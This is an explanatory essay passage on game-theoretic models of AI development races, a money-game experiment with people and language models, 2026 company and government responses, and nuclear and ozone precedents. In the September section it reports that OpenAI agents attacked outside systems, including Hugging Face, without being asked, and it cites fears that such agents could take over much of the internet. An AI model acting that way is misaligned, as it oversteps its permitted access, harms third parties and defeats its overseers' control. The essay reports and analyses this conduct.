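Real developers can slow down, speed up and watch what their rivals do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to increase their capability, from 0 (a standstill) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above, both firms face a hazard *λ* of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the firm pauses above the threshold, the hazard continues until the threshold catches up.

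A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is greater than *β*, both firms profit when they advance together. There is no finishing line, so neither firm can win outright.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the safety threshold. If both advance at speed *g*, which is called pacing, their profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*) and they face no hazard. With a discount rate of *r*, and current profits of 1, this future is worth

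1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

If both race, their profits grow at the full rate, *α* − *β*. But each future profit arrives only if no disaster has happened first, so a constant hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate. Racing is worth

1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

Pacing pays at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger than the one for racing, and this simplifies to

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

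The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace. Pacing is worthwhile if the hazard they avoid is at least that large. This condition no longer depends on the discount rate.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate their model with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which makes the threshold hazard 0.5, or about 5% a year if the unit of time is a decade. With these values, joint pacing is worth 0.4, while joint racing is worth 0.435 if the hazard is 0.3 but only 0.345 if it is 0.9.

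#### From a better outcome to an equilibrium

The condition above compares two joint outcomes, but it does not show whether either firm would gain by deviating alone, which determines the equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh look for strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions and that neither firm would gain by changing alone, whatever those positions are. They find two cutoffs for a constant hazard.

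- **Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*),** racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps the two firms pacing permanently.
- **Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*,** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above (1 − *g*)*α*,** pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With the numbers above, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard rises with distance from the safety threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective" hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

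The lower cutoff is the same expression as the payoff condition, but it needs a separate argument. A firm that breaks away from pacing is at the frontier, so it faces the same hazard as in joint racing, and its profits are at least as high, whatever its rival does. If joint racing has a higher payoff than joint pacing, no response from the rival can deter the firm. Breaking away is unprofitable when joint racing has the lower payoff, as long as the rival starts racing at once.

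The upper cutoff concerns a leading firm that slows to the speed of safety while its rival races on. The firm avoids the hazard but gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of profit growth. This is more than it would lose if both slowed, because the rival's advance still reduces its profits, so slowing alone is worthwhile only at a higher hazard.

Between the cutoffs, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the hazard is 0.9, the leader is at the safety threshold, and its rival would need 0.2 units of time to catch up if the leader slowed down. Continuing to race is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down is worth 0.340 if the rival catches up and keeps racing, and 0.370 if the rival catches up and then paces. Both firms would be better off pacing, but the leader will not slow down unless it expects the rival to pace too.

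A firm that is level with a rival bound to race has no reason to slow down, even when the hazard is very high. The rival's capability sets the frontier, so slowing down would lose profits without reducing the hazard. Above the upper cutoff, racing is not an equilibrium because a firm that was ahead would want to slow down.

Starting late can also rule out pacing. If both firms are already above the safety threshold, pacing requires them to stop advancing and remain exposed to danger until safety catches up. With a hazard of 0.9, they would prefer to keep racing if the wait were longer than about 0.12 units of time, or 15 months if the unit is a decade. Two civilizations with identical incentives could therefore have different outcomes because one noticed the danger sooner.

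Faster safety research favours pacing, because firms gain less by outrunning it. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability could. Patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises as the race goes on, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers ahead, but it does not change the cutoffs when the hazard is constant.

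#### Threats and secrets

Game theorists have long known that rivals who expect to meet again can cooperate when rivals who meet only once would not. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each party gets 2 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 3 if it races alone. Now each round has a probability *w* of being followed by another, and both parties adopt a "grim trigger", which means holding back until the other races and then racing forever. A party that keeps holding back can expect a total of 2/(1 − *w*). A party that races gets 3 immediately and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Holding back is at least as good if *w* is 0.5 or more.

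Fudenberg and Koh similarly prove that a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing among their firms if and only if pacing gives them at least as high a payoff as racing. The result holds as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, which keeps the threat to race credible. Accumulated risk can also favor mutual restraint over a whole contest. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development has the higher payoff in every round, but two players who are always unsafe do worse than two who are always safe once the total risk of losing everything passes about 13%.

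Threats work only if there is a later round in which to carry them out. If Hunter Ash is right that a rival cannot retaliate once someone has a superintelligent AI, *w* falls to almost nothing just when it matters most. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no firm's lead is ever decisive, so the model suits a long commercial or political rivalry better than a race for world domination.

Secrecy weakens the threat as well. In one version of the model, a new system earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible only after a fixed delay, so a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. With the earlier figures and a hazard of 0.6, firms can sustain pacing if the delay is no more than 0.09 units of time, or about 11 months if the unit is a decade. With a hazard of 0.9, they can sustain it with a delay of about six years, and above the upper cutoff they can do so with any delay. Fudenberg and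 Koh therefore expect firms to benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased systems.

Cooperation between the firms is not always safe. When the firms are patient enough and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, both can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Anyone else a disaster would hurt has no say in this bargain.

### When to stop

If safety research never catches up, rivals have to decide how far to go. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop. Neither can restart after stopping. Each advance risks disaster, as if a fatal level of capability lay at some unknown point ahead. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

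A firm stops when the percentage gain in its future profits from going further no longer exceeds the risk of ending them. For example, if another month would raise all its future profits by 2% but has a 3% chance of ending them, it should stop.

How much a firm gains by going further depends on its rival's position. Fudenberg and Koh use two hypothetical firms to set limits on how far the leading firm will go. In every equilibrium, the leading firm goes at least as far as a monopolist whose rival never starts. It also goes no further than a firm that is level with its rival and always believes the rival is about to stop for good. Because of this belief, that firm overestimates what it would gain by continuing.

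The upper limit holds because the firms can observe each other. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and, once alone, will want to stop too. The argument works for any number of firms, since each one that stops leaves a smaller group with the same reason to stop.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how far apart the limits can be. Two firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with capability, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially. With one set of their illustrative values, the monopolist stops after 1.9 units of time, when the hazard has reached 0.43, and the overoptimistic firm stops after 3.5 units, when it has reached 0.8. The cumulative chance of disaster is 44% for the monopolist and 78% for two rivals who both continue to the upper limit, as they do in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot. Competition makes the danger much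 worse in this example, but even a developer with no competitors accepts a nearly even chance of disaster.

#### Slow news

The upper limit no longer holds if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where the hazard is so high that both firms would like to stop immediately. If both do, each firm's future is worth 10, but if both race until disaster strikes, it is worth only 1.18. A firm that stops alone falls behind its rival and remains in danger until the rival notices and stops too.

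Racing for ever is an equilibrium only if news travels more slowly than the rate

*rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*).

With a discount rate of 0.1, a hazard of 1, and *α* and *β* at 0.5 and 0.25, the required rate is 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 units of time. Such low visibility is enough because mutual stopping is worth much more than racing. The required rate rises with impatience and with the gain from capability, and falls as the hazard grows. Even when news is slower than this, there are other equilibria in which both firms stop.

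When news is faster, both firms stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, so they may continue slightly past the point where both want to stop.

#### Doubts about the rival

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", although it might just be reckless or convinced that there is no danger. With the values above and an average delay of 2 units of time, their formulas give three ranges for the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational.

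- **Below 9%,** both firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium, even if both are in fact rational.
- **Between 9% and 17%,** racing to disaster is an equilibrium, and so is an arrangement in which rational firms stop together immediately.
- **Above 17%,** two rational firms might still race for ever, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises. At 50%, it is less than 5%.

These thresholds are low because the technology in the example is so dangerous that even a small chance of mutual restraint is worth the risk of holding back. When the technology is less dangerous, restraint requires more trust. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, two rational firms would race to disaster in every equilibrium unless each thought the other was at least 38% likely to be rational.

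Faster news that a rival has stopped can even do harm, so a partial improvement in monitoring may be worse than none. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the news takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, an equilibrium exists in which rational firms stop together. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3, no such equilibrium exists, because each firm would rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, and so neither stops. Below 0.6, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow so soon that stopping becomes worthwhile again.

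#### When stopping does not end the danger

These results assume that the danger ends when development ends. If a finished system remains dangerous for as long as it exists, a firm deciding whether to stop must compare its gain from continuing with the increase in a hazard it will face anyway. Suppose firms discount the future at 10% a year, and another year of development would permanently add two percentage points to the annual hazard. If the hazard is already 10%, the increase costs a firm about 10% of the value of its future. If the hazard is already 30%, the increase costs only about 5%, because the firm already expects a shorter future. A firm that would gain 7% from the extra year should stop in the first case and continue in the second.

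A severe but steady hazard therefore cannot stop this kind of race, and raising the hazard by the same amount everywhere prolongs the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, existing systems also remain dangerous during a pause, but safety eventually catches up, so pausing still leads to a safer future.

### Why the danger matters here but cancels in Tan's model

In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice between racing and waiting, because waiting does nothing to prevent it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can respond to restraint with restraint, so a party that holds back may remove the danger altogether. The value of doing so depends on how great the danger is.

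Their models also differ from Tan's in what each party can get without winning. Tan's follower gets almost nothing even if no catastrophe occurs, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep earning whether they are ahead or behind. In their models, a firm's only loss from a disaster is its future earnings, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

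Timing also matters. Tan considers a race that is already under way, while Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation model the stage before a race. In their model, which Tan discusses, mutual restraint becomes a stable equilibrium when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

### Could a moratorium serve each side's interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to superpowers. In its model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *a*, where *a* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe means a loss of *C* for each state. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

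Let *p* be the chance that the rival wins when both states make the same choice, and suppose that racing multiplies a state's odds against a pausing rival by *m*. A state will pause if its rival pauses when

*C* ≥ *ap*(1 − 1/*m*)/0.15 − 1,

and it will pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ 0.85*ap*(*m* − 1)/0.15 − 1.

When two states are equally matched, the winner takes everything, and *m* is about 4.5, the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, so a moratorium requires no trust. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9.

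The size of the catastrophe matters even when the rival races. A state that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe, so pausing cuts the overall risk from 15% to about 12%. In Tan's model, a state that pauses while its rival races has no chance of winning.

Unequal states may disagree about whether to pause. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it will pause whatever its rival does once *C* is above 1.4. The weaker state will race against a pausing leader until *C* reaches 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and its rival takes advantage by racing, a situation that Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

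These thresholds are surprisingly low for anyone who thinks that extinction would be hundreds of times as bad as victory would be good. But the model may overstate the appeal of restraint because, in it, a pause eliminates the danger. Each state also makes only one decision, so neither can promise to pause and later break that promise.

#### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) criticize the view that it is in a state's interest to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then argue that two of these payoffs are too high.

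They lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1 to account for dangers including misaligned AI, a preventive war by a state that fears defeat, the misuse of AI by whoever controls it, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Better alignment alone would not prevent the last three. Racing also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

The payoff from racing alone falls to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. A small lead might be worth little on the battlefield, and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres before it grows. Very rapid improvement in AI could produce a larger lead but would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems.

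With the new payoffs, a side whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the side gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. Racing no longer gives a higher payoff in every case, and according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum it is therefore no longer a dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse and sometimes better, so any doubt that the rival will hold back is enough to justify it.

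Their argument is stronger when they add that one state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival will certainly race if the state does, but may hold back if the state holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is greater than one in three. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race either way, because they think no rival is that determined. They also warn that believing a race is inevitable can cause one.

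### Misjudgment and mistrust

One objection is that leaders may misjudge the danger. Roussel and colleagues accept that perceived danger drives decisions, although their model assumes both states know how bad a catastrophe would be. In the pacing example, a true hazard of 0.9 makes pacing better for both firms. But if each firm believes the hazard is 0.3, racing is the only equilibrium in the game they think they are playing. Conitzer doubts that anyone yet understands the risks of recursive self-improvement well enough to estimate them.

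Even leaders who understand the danger may misjudge each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that one side's preparations can persuade the other that mutual restraint is impossible, even when both would prefer it. They recommend agreements with verification and enforcement. They also consider deterring rivals by threatening sabotage, which might slow a race for a time but could lead to war, and works only if both sides already believe in the threat. As algorithms and chips improve, developers may also no longer need the large data centres that are obvious targets.

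A civilization that overestimated the danger might hold back even when its real payoffs favoured racing. Anyone claiming that every civilization would race would therefore have to argue that every species underestimates the danger or distrusts its rivals too much for restraint to work. That may be true, but it would be a fact about minds and institutions.

### What might differ on another world

The models leave the following quantities open. The possibilities in the last column are conjectures.

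| Quantity | Effect on the race | How it might differ elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A greater hazard favours restraint if holding back can reduce it. It may prolong a race if the danger continues after everyone stops. | The kind of AI a species builds may be easier or harder to align. A species might also understand minds well before it can build powerful ones. |
| Patience | Greater patience favours pacing if the hazard rises during the race, but has no effect on the pacing cutoffs if the hazard is constant. | Individuals might live for thousands of years, or care more than humans do about distant descendants. |
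| Gain from leading | A larger gain favours racing. A decisive lead also removes the threat of later retaliation. | Discoveries might spread too quickly for anyone to keep a lead, or slow manufacturing might limit what a lead can achieve. |
| Visibility | Rapid detection of cheating usually helps, but a partial improvement can do harm when trust is low. | AI might require huge installations that everyone can see, or fit into devices that are easy to hide. |
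| Trust | With too little trust, even rational rivals may race to disaster. | Rivals might have a long record of keeping agreements, or be able to read one another's intentions more reliably than humans can. |
| Number of parties | If everyone can see who has stopped, any number of firms can stop together. In Gan's model, more labs usually race harder because each counts a smaller share of the hazard. | The cost of building AI might limit it to one or two developers, or be low enough for thousands to attempt it. |

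## What the human AI race shows

Whether rivals race depends on how they respond to danger, to each other and to one of them being ahead, and the models don't settle how they would respond. Humans are the only species we can observe in this situation. The evidence comes from experiments in which volunteers run a miniature AI race for money, and from what companies and governments have done in the real one.

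### A race for two pounds

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment and published it in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the race. Each player ran an imaginary company and competed against one other player. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last.

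Each round also paid a small amount. The table gives A's payoff and then B's.

| One round | B develops safely | B develops unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **A develops safely** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A develops unsafely** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The two companies divided a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and a company that developed safely paid a cost of 1. These sums were small compared with the final prize of 100, worth £2, which went to whichever company was ahead when the race ended. If the companies were level, they shared it.

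Only the winner, or both players in a tie, faced any danger. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds had half that chance. Losers kept their small earnings no matter how often they had chosen unsafe development.

If players had to be either always safe or always unsafe, they could expect these totals:

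| Highest risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | One unsafe, one safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 5 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 and 5 |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 and 5 |

In the 10% group, being unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. In the other groups, the choice is a stag hunt. But players choose again each round, and one unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, that one round carries a 10% risk and raises the player's expected total from 59 to about 99. As in Armstrong's model, a player does better by being slightly less careful than the rival.

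After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% risk group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose it less often at a 90% risk than at a 60% risk, but they did not. The 10% group was added later. A winner in the 90% group who chose unsafe development 56% of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

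An evolutionary model of the game, in which strategies that earn more become more common, predicts something quite different. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put its predictions for the three groups at 99%, 98% and 2%. People were more careful than predicted when the danger was low and far more reckless when it was high. The model roughly matches their choices only when a lot of random behaviour is added.

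The rival's last choice best predicted what a player would do next. If the rival had just been unsafe, the odds that the player would be unsafe too were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han also measured each player's general appetite for risk beforehand, using a choice among six gambles, and it made no detectable difference.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one analysis, when both players had just been safe, each step by which a player trailed raised that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. If position made no difference, a pattern at least this strong would appear 4.8% of the time, just under the usual limit of 5%. In another analysis, which left out how each player had begun the race, the effect was smaller and the corresponding figure was 11.3%. After a player had just been unsafe,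 the estimates point the other way, with leaders slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested on new data.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported how language models played the same game with the same payoffs, each against a copy of itself. The table gives the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds for six of the seven models they compared with people. The seventh, a Gemini model, fell between the two Gemini models in the table.

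| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (Google) | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (Google) | 83% |

People also differed more from one another than the copies of any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while the two Claude models almost always followed one of two patterns, both of which began with safe moves on each side. Claude Opus 5 came closer to the theory than people did, making unsafe moves almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

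Adding rivals had no consistent effect on how often the models were unsafe. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. This is a poor test of the claim that more rivals mean more danger, because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

It isn't clear how well the models understood what they were doing. Pham and colleagues tested a different and fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The models in the table may do better, but they were easy to sway. When the instructions described a company's executive as a keen gambler instead of a very cautious one, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

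### What such games can and cannot show

A game like this can reveal behavior a theorist might not have guessed, such as how little people cared whether the highest risk was 60% or 90%. But these games leave out most of what might stop a race. The players could not talk, sign an agreement or inspect each other's work, so their choices show only what people do when no agreement is available.

The harm also fell only on the reckless winner, who lost a few pounds while the rival lost nothing. The experiment therefore can't test Tan's claim that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. It can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition either, because nobody played without a rival.

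The comparison with language models bears on whether races are universal. The payoffs were the same for every player, yet some acted unsafely five times as often as others. Predicting what a player will do therefore requires knowing how it decides as well as what it stands to gain. If the same is true of civilizations, the conditional claim needs to include conditions about the minds involved as well as the payoffs. This is weak evidence about other species, because the models all learned from human writing and their makers then trained them to behave in particular ways.

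### The companies in 2026

Several leading competitors in the AI race say they would like everyone to slow down. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if all the others did. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration.

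Companies' calls for a general slowdown don't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, since players in either game have a reason to make them. We could tell only from what a company did when its rivals held back, and no company has been in that position. A company might also call for restraint to help its reputation. But if the calls are sincere, they rule out a third possibility, that the companies prefer racing to holding back together, as players in the 10% group had reason to.

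#### September

Amodei went further on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

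Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a civilization can slow down too early as well as too late, because delay helps only when researchers have something useful to study.

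Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators with the same access to each company as an employee, agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Antitrust laws, which stop rivals from colluding against customers, may also make it harder for companies to agree on precautions.

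*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed that the pace should be slower. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not agree, and three days later he told a conference, "Run as fast as you can" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). Nvidia can profit from a fast race whoever wins because it sells chips to the competitors, and the formal models don't include a party in that position.

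On September 16, 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society sent its president an open letter, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). Later that month, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated research could set off an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). By mid-October, some 400 scientists had called for an international body to regulate AI (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

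#### An accord without a speed limit

The companies signed a much weaker agreement than the one they had called for. On September 29, Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it too, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

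The accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", contains no penalties and does not restrict how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. It may not do much for trust either, because the auditors report to the audited company's board and not to its rivals. Amodei's embedded evaluators might help more, since their job includes reporting incidents and verifying that a company keeps its promises.

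The potential financial rewards of the race were visible the same week. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to being worth more than $2 trillion, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On the day of the accord, OpenAI announced a range of more independent AI products. The New York Times reported that day that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The race models predict this sort of behaviour, though executives with no rivals might have ignored the warnings too.

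Governments did little better. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), but the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei, who welcomed the hotline, wants to pursue coordination with China while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. He also says the United States can pace AI development without losing its lead. That may make pacing easier for Americans to accept, but it gives China less reason to join, since China would have to slow down and stay behind.

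#### Looking for a limit

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to make a slowdown measurable. Companies would adopt common limits on their models, and each would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would rest partly on a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

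Amodei published a second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed laws to limit the speed of development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic. A delay is better evidence than a statement because it sets the company back, which a company that only wanted to look responsible would avoid. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

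The same essay describes an incentive that works against the race. Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies take more interest in the practices. If competition for staff and customers rewards safety, a company can sometimes be careful without losing its position. But this is one executive's account of his own company, and Amodei concedes that Anthropic also speeds up the whole field by staying at the front.

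Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss describes a model only after its first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing well at tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. A company that had reached its limit could keep improving its models this way without breaking the rule, so the limit might redirect the race more than slow it. Similarly, after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships, the signatories competed in building cruisers.

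### The bomb and the ozone layer

Humans have faced comparable choices before, and they have not always raced. The physicists who urged the United States to develop an atomic bomb feared that Germany would have one first, and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter of August 1939 that such bombs might be possible. In 1942, the German army gave up on building a bomb in time for the war. By the end of 1944, American investigators had learned from captured papers that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed, and the work that fear of Germany had started continued without that fear to the first test in July 1945.

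In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its own bombs once an inspection system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the two sides never agreed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons. Rivals later reached some agreements, most easily where they could check on each other. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, because the superpowers could not agree on inspections.

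Countries had much more success with chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, gases that companies used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers.

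The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol's original controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. On these figures, restraint was its best choice whatever other countries did, so it didn't need to be unusually noble or to trust anyone. DuPont, the largest producer, could also hope to profit from selling substitutes.

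The treaty penalized countries that stayed out by barring members from trading CFCs with them. It also gave poorer countries more time to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do so. Cheating could be detected by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The slow detection did limited harm because ozone loss is gradual, but a similar delay might do a great deal of harm in an AI race, where a few months could be decisive.

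The table sets the conditions side by side.

| Condition | Atomic bombs, 1939–1949 | CFCs, from 1987 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from being ahead | Governments expected a great military advantage. | More CFCs brought no strategic advantage, and new substitutes could be profitable. | Companies expect huge profits, and governments fear losing power to rivals. |
| Cost of holding back alone | Possibly defeat in war | Small beside the benefits | Loss of a commercial or military lead |
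| Who suffers the harm | Mainly the enemy, until both sides have bombs | Everyone, gradually | Possibly everyone, and perhaps suddenly |
| Can rivals see cheating? | They could detect tests, but not most of the work before them. | Yes, from measurements of the air | They can see large data centres, but not most of the research inside. |
| Penalty for cheating | None that both sides accepted | Restrictions on trade | None in the accord |

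AI is like CFCs in that the harm can come back to whoever causes it, but on the other points it is closer to nuclear weapons. Scientists also had clear physical evidence of damage to the ozone layer, whereas experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

The United States and the Soviet Union were the main rivals in the nuclear race, and both joined the Montreal Protocol. Neither human nature nor the absence of a world government can therefore explain, on its own, why humans raced to build nuclear weapons but restrained the use of ozone-depleting chemicals. The contrast supports the conditional claim, since the same species acted differently under different conditions. But these are two famous cases, and historians could find others that fit the claim less well.

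### What one case can support

Humanity is racing to build AI that many of its own developers consider dangerous. This one example shows that a technological civilization can be intelligent enough to build such AI without being wise enough to avoid rushing.

One case is much weaker evidence of how common such races are. Suppose one person believes that every technological civilization races and another believes that half of them do. Our civilization was twice as likely to race if the first person is right, so the fact that it is racing favours that view by only two to one. Someone who began by treating every proportion from 0% to 100% as equally likely could conclude from our case only that the true proportion is probably between 16% and 99%.

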